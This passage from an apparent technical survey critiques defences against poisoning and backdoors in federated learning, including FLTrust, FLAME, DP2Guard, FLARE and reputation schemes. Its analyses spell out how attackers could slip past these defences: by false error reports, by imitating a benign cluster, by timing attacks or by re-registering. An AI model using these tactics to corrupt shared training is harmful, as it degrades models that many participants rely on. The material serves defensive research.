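| 60% | 21 | 68 | 8 | 13 |
| 80% | 90 | 90 | 11 | 90 |
| 100% | 90 | 90 | 80 | 90 |

A moderate bias in the root dataset does no visible harm until someone attacks, so an operator who tested FLTrust only without attackers could accept a dataset that offers little protection. At 80% bias on CIFAR-10, however, the model is no better than guessing even when all clients are benign.

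The class biases in the earlier cat example show how a gap in the root data can lower the trust scores of clients that have the missing data. Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and the root dataset has equal numbers of nine classes but no cats. The server's update then lowers the cat bias by an amount proportional to 0.1 and raises each of the other nine by 0.011. The update from a client that has only cats raises the cat bias by 0.9 and lowers each of the others by 0.1. The two updates point in opposite directions on these ten parameters, with a cosine of −1. The biases therefore push this client's trust score down, although the model's other parameters also affect it.

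Even a perfectly representative root dataset reduces the influence of a minority. If twelve benign clients send (1, 0) and four send (0, 1), their average is (0.75, 0.25), and a representative root dataset gives an x₀ in the same direction. The cosine with x₀ is 0.95 for each majority client and 0.32 for each minority client. The four minority clients make up 25% of the group but receive 10% of the weight. They would have even less influence under a rule with f̂ = 4.

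Cao and colleagues cite a practical root dataset for word prediction, which Google creates by having its employees type on its phone keyboard. Employees may write differently from the keyboard's other users, particularly those who use other languages or dialects. The bias experiment varied only the mix of classes, so it does not show how FLTrust treats clients whose examples of a class differ from those in the root dataset. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset.

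### Scores based on error

*Zeno* (2018) had already proposed scoring updates without comparing their directions. The server treats every update as suspect and scores it with a stochastic zero-order oracle, which evaluates the error function on random examples without computing a gradient. Because benign clients are likely to come under suspicion too, the server ranks the updates by score instead of applying a fixed threshold, but someone must still decide how many of them to use. The paper claims that the method tolerates any number of faulty clients and proves that it converges as fast as training without faults.

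Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2026), in *FedAgain*, also use error, but they leave the measurement to the clients, so the server needs no data of its own. Before training, client i measures the average error Eᵢ of the current model on its own validation data. After training, the server computes the distance Dᵢ between the client's model and the current one. The trust score is

sᵢ = 1 / (EᵢDᵢ + ε), with ε = 0.001,

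and the server averages the clients' models with weights proportional to these scores. A client with E = 0.25 and D = 0.8 has a score of about 5.0, while one with E = 0.5 and D = 0.6 has about 3.3, so the first client counts one and a half times as much.

FedAgain is designed to identify types of kidney stone in images from several hospitals, where blur and poor lighting can degrade a site's images. The main experiments trained a network for only ten rounds with ten clients and averaged the accuracy over seven sets of stone images. When 40% of the clients had severely corrupted data, FedAgain reached 72.9%, compared with 68.1% for plain averaging and 64.6% for Bulyan, which selects updates much as Krum does and then trims them. The coordinate-wise median did best, with 75.1%. In another test, with 30% corrupted clients and a Dirichlet α of 0.5, the median again did best, with 72.9% compared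 with 71.8% for FedAgain. That difference is far smaller than the variation between datasets, which was about ten points for each rule.

Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues justify FedAgain despite these results by arguing that the median requires knowing the number of Byzantine clients. This is wrong, because the coordinate-wise median doesn't use that number. FedAgain did score slightly higher than the median when each client specialised in two types of stone (75.0% against 74.0%), but plain averaging scored 75.3% in the same test. FedAgain's results also varied less between datasets than the median's.

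A more serious weakness is that the server must rely on the error each client reports. Suppose nine benign clients each have ED = 0.2 and one attacker reports E = 0. The benign scores are about 5 and the attacker's is 1,000, which gives it 96% of the total weight. The attacker can send a model as far from the current one as it likes, because zero times any distance is zero. A client that returns the current model unchanged has D = 0 and gets the same weight, which almost stops training. The experiments used corrupted images as faults, so they don't show how the method handles false reports.

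The formula also penalises honest clients whose data contain something the model has not yet learned. If the model has not been trained on a kind of stone that one hospital treats, E will be high there, and D will be high too because the hospital will need a large update to correct the model. With E = 2 and D = 1, its score would be 0.5, a tenth of a typical client's score in the example.

### FLAME and the majority cluster

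If neither the server nor the clients can provide a trustworthy reference, the server can only compare the updates with one another. Some early defences sorted the updates into two clusters and always discarded the smaller one. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points out that this rule removes many benign clients when nobody is attacking. The rule also fails when attackers plant several backdoors at once, because with only two clusters, at least one malicious group may end up with the benign clients.

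FLAME processes each round in four steps. Here wᵢ is client i's model and wₜ the current model.

1. The server computes the cosine distance 1 − wᵢ·wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖) for every pair of clients.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups and labels the remaining points as outliers. The smallest permitted cluster has n/2 + 1 members, so there can be only one. The server excludes every client outside it.
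3. It sets M to the median length of all n updates, including the excluded ones, and clips the accepted updates to that length.
4. It averages the clipped updates and adds random noise with standard deviation λM to every parameter of the new model.

The clustering is meant to exclude models that point in an unusual direction, clipping shortens long updates, and the noise is meant to erase any backdoor that gets past both. M falls as updates shrink during training, so there is no need to choose a clipping length in advance. If fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, the median stays within the range of benign lengths, but attackers can push it towards the top of that range. For example, if seven of 16 clients are attackers and all send very long updates, M becomes the average of the two longest benign lengths. Without an attack, clipping shortens about half of the updates in every round.

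The remaining constants are the minimum cluster size and λ, which the operator derives from two privacy parameters:

λ = (1/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Differential privacy ensures that when the data change, the probability of any outcome changes by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Nguyen and colleagues reason that if poisoned data can hardly change the model, the backdoor is gone. Their formal argument about which updates need more noise covers only linear models, and they rely on experiments for neural networks.

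Noise small enough to be usable provides almost no such guarantee. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, λ is 4.8, so the noise in each parameter would be almost five times as large as the whole median update. In a model with 100,000 parameters, λ must fall to about 0.003 for the total noise to be no larger than one update. That corresponds to an ε of about 1,500, and a bound with a factor of e^1500 is too loose to rule anything out. Any success at such settings must come from the clustering, the clipping or the practical effect of noise on backdoors, and has to be shown experimentally.

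Nguyen and colleagues report that FLAME removed backdoors in image classification, word prediction and network intrusion detection, with a negligible effect on the model's ordinary performance. These results are little evidence of which benign clients lost their influence. With 16 clients, the minimum cluster size is nine, so the server can exclude up to seven benign clients in a round under FLAME's rules.

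### DP2Guard's separation check

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Guard*, return to two clusters but add a check that is supposed to spare benign clients when nobody attacks. Two servers hold masked halves of each update, and the one that looks for attackers sees only how each update differs from the average. It proceeds as follows:

1. It takes zᵢ = xᵢ − x̄, where x̄ is the average update, and finds the direction v along which the zᵢ vary most.
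2. It gives each client a spectral score pᵢ = (zᵢ·v)², which is high for a client that lies far out in that direction.
3. It computes qᵢ, the median cosine between zᵢ and the other clients' zⱼ.
4. It divides the points (pᵢ, qᵢ) into two clusters with K-means, a method that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres.
5. It compares the distance between the centres with the threshold a(d₁ + d₂)/2, where d₁ and d₂ are the average distances of the members from their own centre, and a is a constant above 1.

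If the distance between the cluster centres is below the threshold, the server accepts every client. Otherwise, it treats the smaller cluster as malicious. For example, if d₁ is 0.2, d₂ is 0.4 and a is 2, the threshold is 0.6. The server then excludes no one if the centres are 0.5 apart, but excludes the smaller cluster if they are 0.9 apart. The server also gives each client a trust score of 1/(1 + its distance from the benign centre) and blends this with scores from earlier rounds.

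The check depends heavily on a, for which Han and colleagues give no value. K-means always produces two clusters with separate centres, even from one ordinary group. Suppose all clients are benign, their positions along v follow a normal distribution and their median cosines are about equal. The spectral scores are squares, so a few are much larger than the rest. K-means puts the highest 14% of scores into the smaller cluster, and the distance between the centres is 3.8 times the average within-cluster distance. Any a below 3.8 would therefore exclude about seven of 50 benign clients in a round without an attack. However, a high a may let attackers pass the check if their scores scatter widely, because the scatter raises the threshold.

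Han and colleagues tested the method with 50 clients over 300 rounds, with 10% to 40% of the clients malicious. They used a Dirichlet α of 0.5 for the heterogeneous setting and included FLTrust, published five years earlier, as a baseline. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 with 40% of clients malicious. DnC also looks for the direction of greatest variation but needs the number of attackers set in advance, and ShieldFL compares cosines on encrypted updates.

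| Method | Flipped labels | Fang attack | Min-Max attack | Min-Sum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40.3 | 10.0 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 55.0 | 24.3 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| DnC | 65.0 | 58.5 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| ShieldFL | 64.5 | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
| FLTrust | 63.2 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 62.2 |
| DP2Guard | 66.4 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

In the Fang attack, malicious clients push against the benign direction as hard as the aggregation rule allows. Min-Max and Min-Sum keep malicious updates within the natural variation of the benign ones. FLTrust ranked second against the Fang attack and fourth against the other three, always three to five points behind DP2Guard. It did far better than Multi-Krum and was close to newer methods. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower than in the original experiments, but the two studies used different networks, data splits and numbers of rounds. Reyes-Amezcua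 and colleagues did not include FLTrust in their 2026 comparison.

The ranking comes from the developers of the winning method, and there are other reasons for caution. Multi-Krum's accuracies at 20%, 30% and 40% malicious clients (58.0, 52.2 and 43.6) are identical under Min-Max and Min-Sum, which would rarely happen in separate training runs. The paper's pseudo-code also uses a different clustering method and omits the separation check, so it is unclear which version Han and colleagues tested. Even if the version were known, the results couldn't isolate the effect of the check, because DP2Guard's weights also carry over evidence from earlier rounds.

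In training runs without attackers, Han and colleagues found that DP2Guard converged smoothly to a competitive accuracy. They did not count how many benign clients the server excluded, which would have tested the check directly.

### When the largest cluster is not benign

The separation check can show that the clients form two groups, but an attack is only one possible reason. In the earlier example with twelve benign clients at 0 and four at 1, the average distance within each cluster is zero. The threshold is then zero for any a, and the server treats the four unusual clients as malicious. FLAME also excludes these four if the directions of the clients' models are divided just as clearly, because the cluster of twelve exceeds the minimum size of nine and the other four become outliers. Both methods thus wrongly exclude the same four clients as a rule with f̂ = 4, even though neither uses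 a preset f̂.

Both also assume that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, but this does not ensure that the largest cluster is mostly benign. Suppose nine benign clients form groups of five and four, perhaps because they use two kinds of medical scanner. Seven Byzantine clients imitate the group of four closely enough to join its cluster. The server keeps this cluster of eleven and excludes the other five benign clients. Filtering has raised the Byzantine share from 44% of all clients to 64% of accepted clients.

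The attackers' updates have to stay close to those of the group they imitate, which limits what they can do in one round. They can still bias the model towards that group's data and away from the excluded clients' data, and small changes in the same direction add up over many rounds. To do this, they need to know roughly what updates the smaller benign group sends, for example from holding similar data.

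FLTrust is less vulnerable to this tactic because a client's score does not depend on how many clients are in its cluster. If the root dataset covers both kinds of scanner, the five excluded clients would normally have a positive cosine similarity and keep some of their weight. The seven attackers would also have positive scores, and their number would still affect the average.

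## Reputations kept across rounds

Apart from DP2Guard's, the trust scores described so far use evidence from a single round. A server that keeps each client's reputation across rounds can detect an attacker whose updates look only slightly odd in one round but stand out over fifty. It can also restore the weight of a benign client that sends one bad update, perhaps after a hardware fault, and then behaves normally.

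### How weak evidence accumulates

Suppose the server computes an anomaly score for every client in every round. Benign clients' scores vary around 0 with a standard deviation of σ, and an attacker's scores vary around 0.5σ. The server flags any client whose average score so far is above 0.25σ. The standard deviation of an average over T rounds is σ/√T, so the server makes fewer mistakes as T grows.

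| Rounds | Chance of flagging a given benign client | Chance of missing a given attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 21% | 21% |
| 50 | 4% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The calculation assumes that only attackers differ permanently from the rest. If a benign client's unusual data also puts its scores around 0.5σ, the server flags it with 99.4% probability after 100 rounds. Keeping scores across rounds therefore prevents false exclusions caused by chance but makes those caused by unusual data more likely. The lower bound of Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, described earlier, also applies to servers with complete records, so no scoring method can remove this problem in general.

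### Early designs

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defense against an attacker who registers many fake clients, known as Sybils. The server adds up each client's past updates and compares the totals. It gives less weight to clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction, on the assumption that fake clients share a goal while benign clients have varied data.

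*Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) describes adaptive federated averaging, which discards updates that differ too much from the combined one. The method also uses each client's record to estimate how likely it is to send good updates, weights the client's updates by that estimate, and blocks clients whose records are bad enough. In *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), the server predicts each client's next update from that client's history and flags clients whose updates repeatedly do not match the predictions.

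FoolsGold can fail badly when benign clients resemble one another. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested it on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 40 of which swapped labels in fixed pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on). The model's accuracy, averaged over all rounds, was 0.36% when clients had similar data and 3.58% when their data differed more (Dirichlet α = 1). Guessing would score 10%, so the model must have learned the swapped labels, which suggests that FoolsGold suppressed the benign majority and kept the attackers. Rahman and colleagues attribute the failure to heterogeneity, but accuracy was lower when clients had similar data. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and similar data, FoolsGold reached 70.1%, almost the best of nine methods.

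### How FLARE scores a client

Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, combine three scores into one reputation. (An unrelated method from 2022 has the same name.) Every client starts at 0.5, and in each round the server computes the following for each participant:

1. Consistency, r₁. The server takes the cosine between the client's update and a running average of that client's own past updates. The new r₁ is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times this cosine.
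2. Anomaly, r₂. For each parameter, the server divides the update's deviation from the round's mean by the standard deviation across the round's updates, and combines the results into one distance d. The score is 1 if d is at most 2.5, and exp(−0.5(d − 2.5)) otherwise.
3. Temporal behaviour, r₃ = 0.7p + 0.3/(1 + v), where p is the share of recent rounds in which the client took part and v is the variance of its response times.

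The reputation R is a weighted average of the three scores. Each round, the server gives more weight to scores that vary among clients and separate previously suspected clients from the rest. It also raises the weight of r₂ early in training and the weight of r₁ late in training, when benign updates should be steady. If it has recently detected a particular kind of attack, it raises the weight of the score best suited to that attack.

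r₁ compares a client with its own past, so it does not penalise a benign client for having unusual data. It also hardly affects an attacker that flips labels from the first round onwards, because that attacker is consistent too. In discussing their results, Younesi and colleagues describe r₁ as a measure of how a client's update affects the model's performance, but the formula does not measure that.

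As printed, the anomaly score depends on the size of the network, because the squared distances in a round average out to the number of parameters. The smallest network in the experiments has 431,000 parameters, so a typical d is about 656 and r₂ is practically zero for every client. The server could avoid this by averaging over the parameters, but then large attacks could pass. With ten clients in a round, two attackers that send the same very distant update would inflate the mean and the standard deviation so much that each would lie only about 2 standard deviations from the mean and get the full score of 1.

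The third score can penalise benign clients for poor connections. It is also low for everyone if p counts all recent rounds, because the server in the experiments picks 10 of 100 clients per round. A client that always answers on time would then average 0.37.

### A threshold that falls during an attack

The server compares each reputation with a moving threshold,

Θ = 0.5 + 0.4 × convergence − 0.5 × anomaly rate,

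where the anomaly rate is the fraction of recent updates that it found suspicious. Clients with R of at least Θ are trusted, those between Θ/2 and Θ are suspicious and keep part of their weight, and those below Θ/2 are untrusted and have no influence.

The minus sign makes the server more lenient as it detects more anomalies. If convergence is 0.5, Θ is 0.7 with no anomalies, 0.6 when a fifth of updates are anomalous and 0.5 when two fifths are. The sign is deliberate, since Younesi and colleagues explain that a lower threshold avoids excluding too many clients during an attack. The paper's abstract might lead a reader to expect the opposite, because it describes adjusting strictness to recent attack intensity.

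Lowering the exclusion cut-off Θ/2 when more clients look anomalous is sensible if most of the anomalies are false alarms. If they are real, an attacker who controls several clients can exploit this. Two of the ten clients in a round could send obviously anomalous updates, which would lower the cut-off by 0.05 and make the attacker's subtler clients harder to exclude.

The weight of a suspicious client is also unclear. The paper's text gives trusted clients a weight of 1 and suspicious clients a weight of R/Θ, but the aggregation formula and the algorithm weight both by R times the size of the client's dataset. The next table shows the difference for equal datasets and Θ = 0.6.

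| Reputation | Weight in the text | Weight in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The suspicious client at 0.4 has 67% of the influence of a client at 0.9 under the text's version and 44% under the algorithm's. The algorithm also gives trusted clients unequal weights. In both versions the weight drops abruptly at Θ/2, from 0.5 to 0 in the text and from 0.3 to 0 in the algorithm.

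### What soft exclusion gains and costs

Soft exclusion is a compromise between the two situations that the server cannot tell apart. In the earlier example with twelve clients at 0 and four at 1, the right answer is 0.25 if the four are benign and 0 if they are attackers. If the server gives each of the four a weight of s and each of the others a weight of 1, the weighted average is 4s/(12 + 4s).

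| Weight s | Result | Error if the four are benign | Error if the four are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exclusion) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.43 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 (plain mean) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A weight of 0.43 halves the largest possible error. Giving suspects partial weight works only because the attackers' values are limited. If the four attackers sent 1,000 instead of 1, a weight of 0.43 would give a result of 125. No rule that always leaves suspects some weight can be (f, κ)-robust, because such a rule does not return the shared value when all benign clients agree. To limit the values, FLARE shortens every update to the median length in the round, as FLAME does.

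### Unequal gains and losses

As described in the paper's text, FLARE adds 0.05 to a client's reputation after a benign round and subtracts 0.15 after a suspicious one, keeping the score between 0 and 1. A client therefore needs three benign rounds to make up for one suspicious round.

Consider a client that misbehaves in a share q of the rounds in which it takes part, and suppose the server detects every bad round. Away from the limits, its reputation changes on average by

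(1 − q) × gain − q × loss

per round. This is negative only if q exceeds gain/(gain + loss), which is 0.25 for FLARE's values. Turned round, the loss must be more than (1 − q)/q times the gain for the client to lose reputation on average. At q = 0.3, that factor is 2.33. FLARE's adaptive attackers misbehave in 30% of rounds and its loss is three times its gain, so they do lose reputation, but only slowly.

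Detection is never perfect, so a client's reputation generally depends on the share of rounds in which the server flags it, correctly or not. The next table gives the average change in reputation per round.

| Share of bad rounds, q | Server detects all bad rounds | Server detects 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.030 | +0.034 |
| 0.20 | +0.010 | +0.018 |
| 0.25 | 0 | +0.010 |
| 0.30 | −0.010 | +0.002 |
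| 0.50 | −0.050 | −0.030 |

At q = 0.3, the attacker gains reputation unless the server detects more than 83% of the bad rounds. A benign client that the server flags in 30% of rounds because of unusual data loses reputation as fast as an attacker caught in 30% of rounds.

The slow decline matters because FLARE's training lasts only 200 rounds. With ten of 100 clients selected per round, each client takes part about 20 times. At an average change of −0.010 each time, an attacker that starts at 0.5 would fall only to 0.3, which is the exclusion cut-off when Θ is 0.6. Chance has a larger effect, since the random part of the change over 20 rounds has a standard deviation of about 0.4, twice the average drop. Some attackers would be excluded after two rounds, while others would finish training with a high reputation.

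An attacker that knows the rates can time its attacks to avoid exclusion. Suppose Θ stays at 0.6 and the attacker has built up a reputation of 1. It attacks four times in a row, with text weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0.92, and ends with a reputation of 0.40, still above the cut-off. Twelve good rounds bring it back to 1. It can repeat this cycle throughout training, attacking in a quarter of its rounds at nearly full weight. A larger penalty would reduce the attacker's share of bad rounds, but benign clients would also lose more reputation for each false alarm.

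The printed algorithm differs from this scheme. It adds 0.05 for every client above Θ/2, so suspicious clients also gain reputation and only untrusted clients lose it. Whenever the server picks a client, it also recomputes R from the three scores, overwriting the earlier gain or loss. Untrusted clients that it does not pick lose another 0.15 each round. If the server picks only clients that meet the reputation threshold, as described for the experiments, an untrusted client cannot recover. The gain-and-loss calculation therefore applies to the method in the text, but the experiments may have tested a different one.

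### FLARE's experiments

Younesi and colleagues trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), mostly at Dirichlet α = 0.3, and repeated each configuration five times. They tested flipped labels, random noise, enlarged updates, the adaptive attack, and two attacks that imitate benign updates. In ALIE ("A Little Is Enough"), attackers estimate the mean and spread of benign updates and send a plausible update shifted in a harmful direction. In Statistical Mimicry, which the paper introduces, an attacker mixes its own honest update with a synthetic one and adds a small push in the same direction every round.

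The FLARE paper compares its method with seven others, including FLTrust, FLAME and the reputation system RepuNet, and reports that FLARE converged fastest and had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy throughout. With no attack and similar data on all clients, FLARE reached the target accuracy in about 58 rounds on MNIST, 70 on CIFAR-10 and 77 on SVHN.

They also removed one component at a time. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent when Byzantine clients send noise.

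| Version | 5% Byzantine | 30% Byzantine | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete FLARE | 92.2 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| Without soft exclusion | 83.5 | 76.7 | 6.8 |
| Without the moving threshold | 85.8 | 79.7 | 6.1 |
| Without reputation decay | 87.9 | 80.0 | 7.9 |
| Without privacy noise | 90.4 | 83.3 | 7.1 |

Soft exclusion made the largest difference of any component, but its effect barely changed with the share of attackers, at 8.7 points with 5% attackers and 8.4 with 30%. A component that mainly stopped attackers should matter more when there are more of them. Soft exclusion may instead have helped by keeping benign clients that a hard cut-off would have removed. A run without attackers would test this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include one.

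The last row is odd because accuracy fell by about two points when the noise was removed from FLARE. Clients add this random noise to their updates to protect their data, and the server has to compute all the scores from the noisy versions, so removing it should make both training and detection easier. Younesi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that privacy and robustness are compatible, but they don't explain why noise would improve the model.

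Attackers that imitate benign updates did far more damage, although memory of past rounds was supposed to help most against them. With 20% of clients malicious, the reported accuracy under ALIE is 86.3% on MNIST, 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on SVHN. Under Statistical Mimicry, it is 82.6%, 71.5% and 51.1% on the same datasets. The model's loss under ALIE also rose, from 1.49 to 3.85 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.46 to 2.16 on SVHN.

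These accuracies also match, almost exactly, the paper's F1 scores for detecting malicious clients under the same attacks (0.863, 0.293 and 0.226 for ALIE). F1 combines precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious clients that the server flags. Accuracy and detection F1 measure different things, so they should not match in six cases. The same table reports an F1 of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 without an attack, but with no malicious clients to detect, F1 would be zero or undefined. The scores probably measure how well the model classifies images. If they instead measure how well the server recognises benign clients, an F1 of 0.855 without an attack means that the server wrongly flagged a quarter of them. In either case, the table is not good evidence that FLARE detects attackers.

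### Reputations as running averages

Hybrid Reputation Aggregation, from Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025), in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, replaces gains and losses with an average. In each round, the server takes the geometric median of the clients' models and measures each client's distance Δ from it. A score φ is 1 up to Δ = 3, falls in a straight line to 0 at Δ = 7 and stays there. The reputation becomes

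new r = ρ × old r + (1 − ρ) × φ,

and the client's weight is r × φ. The operator sets ρ, for which the paper gives no value. With ρ = 0.9, one round at φ = 0 lowers a perfect reputation to 0.9, and the client regains half of the loss in about seven good rounds.

Reputation rises and falls at the same rate here, so it settles at the client's average φ. A client that misbehaves in 30% of rounds and is caught every time keeps a reputation of about 0.7, whereas FLARE's unequal rates would eventually reduce it to zero. The current φ protects the server when it detects misbehavior, and the reputation adds protection when φ misses it, but only 30% as much in this case.

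Sheikhi and colleagues tested the method on network traffic records from their own 5G testbed and from a public benchmark. Ten clients, seven of them malicious, trained a logistic regression model to tell attacks from normal traffic. The method reached 98.66% accuracy on the 5G data, compared with 96.15% for Bulyan, 74.02% for FLTrust and 23.73% for Krum. On the benchmark, it reached 96.60%, compared with 88.73% for Bulyan. Judging from the published precision and recall, about 12% of the benchmark's test records are attacks, so a model that labelled every record as normal would score about 88%.

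The paper's most useful experiment tested each half of the method alone on the 5G data. The current φ alone gave 84.77%, and reputation alone gave 78.52%. Adding reputation to the current φ gained 13.9 points, the most direct measurement of memory's value in any of these papers. Reputation alone did worst because every client starts with the same record, so attackers keep their influence until their records worsen.

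The result depends on how the seven attackers behaved, because the method can survive a malicious majority only if the attackers send different models. If all seven had sent the same model, it would have been the geometric median, since more than half of the clients would have sent it. The attackers would then have had perfect reputations, and any benign client at a distance of more than 7 from them would have lost all its weight.

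The distances 3 and 7 are preset thresholds. Raising the upper one from 7 to 10 lowered accuracy to 94.57%, and raising it to 20 lowered accuracy to 72.60%. Missed attacks are the more likely cause, because a higher upper limit lets in more updates under the formula Sheikhi and colleagues use. They instead attribute the drop to over-conservative settings that exclude benign clients. A suitable distance, like the clipping length M, also depends on the size and scale of the model.

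The paper's statistical tests are unusable. It reports that all p-values are below 0.05, but six of the nine in its table are above it, including 0.66 for the comparison with Krum. The 0.66 cannot be right either, because a gap of 75 points over five runs with a standard deviation of 18 would give a p-value of about 0.001.

### Counting good and bad rounds

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with no central server, in which participants score one another using discounted counts of good rounds (a) and bad rounds (b). Both counts start at 1 for each participant. After every round, both shrink to 95% of their value, then a rises by one if the round was good, or b if it was bad. The reputation is a/(a + b). The total a + b levels off at 20, and a round loses half its weight in about 14 rounds.

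The counts show how much history a participant has, which the ratio does not. A newcomer and a veteran with a mixed record can both have a reputation of 0.5, but the veteran's counts are larger. The system uses 1/(a + b) as a measure of uncertainty and keeps participants with little history out of sensitive decisions.

At least three evaluators check whether the participant's update improves the model on separate parts of a public benchmark, and a majority vote decides whether the round was good. For CIFAR-10, the benchmark consists of 5,000 images from the training set. It plays the same role as FLTrust's root dataset but affects the weights only through many yes-or-no verdicts. A benign participant can still receive bad verdicts round after round if the benchmark does not cover its data.

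Jia and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 machines in nine cloud regions. Of these, 200 trained the model, with 100 picked for each round. At Dirichlet α = 0.5 and with 20% of participants reversing their updates, the system reached 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.1% for FLTrust and 71.4% for BALANCE, the best decentralised alternative. Under the ALIE attack, the system reached 67.3% and Krum 58.4%. Without attackers and at α = 0.1, the system was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than plain averaging. The figures come from single runs, and Jia and colleagues do not claim that the small gaps are meaningful.

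Reputations took about 50 of the 100 rounds to separate benign participants from unreliable ones. Until then, the method did about as well as plain averaging, so tracking reputations gave no protection. Afterwards, benign participants were above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The unreliable participants' scores are hard to reconcile with the formula, because they sent wrong updates 40% of the time and their reputation should therefore settle near 0.60, or 0.57 with the paper's estimate of how often the evaluators err.

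Even after the reputations of reliable and unreliable participants separate, weighting by reputation only limits the damage. If 20% of participants have a reputation of 0.40 and the rest 0.85, the unreliable group still holds 10.5% of the total weight. OpenCLAW-Nexus does not limit the length of updates during aggregation, so a large enough update can still determine the result. As a further defence, participants accept or reject each new model in a vote weighted by reputation.

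### Counters that expire and counters that do not

In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026), the server temporarily reduces the weight of clients it flags as suspicious. Each client reports its average training error, or loss. The server flags the client if the loss jumps sharply from one round to the next, or if it hardly changes while still high. A flag sets the client's counter to M, and the counter falls by one in every round without a new flag. The client has a fixed reduced weight as long as its counter is above zero.

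The paper gives no values for M, the reduced weight or the cut-offs. With M = 5, a client flagged at random in 30% of rounds has full weight only when it is not flagged in the current round or the previous four, which happens 17% of the time. A benign client with false alarms in 10% of rounds would have reduced weight in 41% of rounds. One bad round can also count twice. If the loss goes from 0.5 to 1.5 and back to 0.5, the relative changes are 200% and 67%, and both may exceed the limit.

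The evidence is thin. Bhaskar and colleagues trained on MNIST for 20 rounds with five clients, one of them malicious, and compared their method only with plain averaging. Their method reached 84% accuracy, and plain averaging reached 41%. They say the attacker manipulated its reported loss, but plain averaging ignores reported losses, so this alone could not have lowered its accuracy. The malicious client must also have sent harmful updates, which the paper does not describe. The method would also never flag an attacker that reports a smoothly falling loss.

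AntiFLipper also relies on a client's own report, but its counter never resets. Before training, each client measures the accuracy of the current model on its own labelled data. A client with flipped labels should find the model much less accurate than other clients do. The server then does the following:

1. It starts every client at a trust score of 1/N, where N is the number of clients.
2. It takes the difference between the client's accuracy and the average, squares it and multiplies it by 0.1. It adds the result to the trust score if the client is above average and subtracts it otherwise.
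3. From the third round on, it records a violation whenever a client's score is below 0.0005.
4. It excludes a client permanently after six violations, which need not be consecutive.
5. It rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and uses them as weights.

The cut-off of 0.0005 is 5% of an equal share when there are 100 clients (0.01 each), but only 1% when there are 20 (0.05 each). The starting share also determines how long a weak client stays in training. Suppose a benign client has unusual data on which the model is always ten percentage points less accurate than average. Its score falls by 0.001 per round, so with 100 clients it reaches zero after about ten rounds and the server excludes the client after about 15. With 20 clients, the server excludes the same client after about 55 rounds.

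In the main experiments, 40% of clients flipped all their labels, and the other clients' data were similar or mildly heterogeneous (α = 1). Rahman and colleagues report that the server found all 40 attackers among 100 clients by round 11 on MNIST, and all eight among 20 by round 18 on CIFAR-10, without excluding any honest clients. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10, their method's accuracy averaged 68.2% over all rounds, compared with 64.6% for LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels, and 37.8% for FLAME. Combining the updates took 48 milliseconds per round, compared with 1,334 for FLAME, because the server never compares updates with one another.

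The paper acknowledges that the method needs a protected program on every client, because an attacker could otherwise report an average accuracy and escape detection. It also notes that a benign client with persistently unusual data may look the same as one with flipped labels. This would be more common at α = 0.1, which the paper did not test.

In another test, clients poisoned their data only once every 15 rounds, and CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed above 70%. A run of 100 rounds contains only about six such attacks, which is also the number of violations needed for exclusion. Accuracy may therefore have stayed high because the attacks were rare rather than because the server detected them well. The paper gives neither detection counts nor the accuracy of plain averaging for this schedule.

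### Clients the server rarely sees

In all these experiments, clients return often. They take part in about one round in ten in FLARE, about one in two in OpenCLAW-Nexus, and every round in AntiFLipper until the server excludes them. If 1,000 phones took part in each round, out of the ten million that Sun and colleagues consider realistic, each phone would take part an average of 0.1 times in 1,000 rounds. Nearly every phone that took part would send only one update, and would still have its starting reputation when it did. Stored reputations are better suited to a group of hospitals, where the same few clients take part in every round.

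The record must also stay attached to the client. FLARE assumes that clients cannot forge identities. If they can, an attacker with a bad record may register again under a new identity. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, newcomers start with a score of 0.5 and unreliable participants fall below 0.40, so an unreliable participant would raise its score by registering again. Jia and colleagues therefore bar new identities from coordinating the aggregation and from the most sensitive votes for 100 cycles. This makes new identities less attractive to attackers, but benign newcomers have to wait just as long.

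## Controllers that adjust thresholds during training

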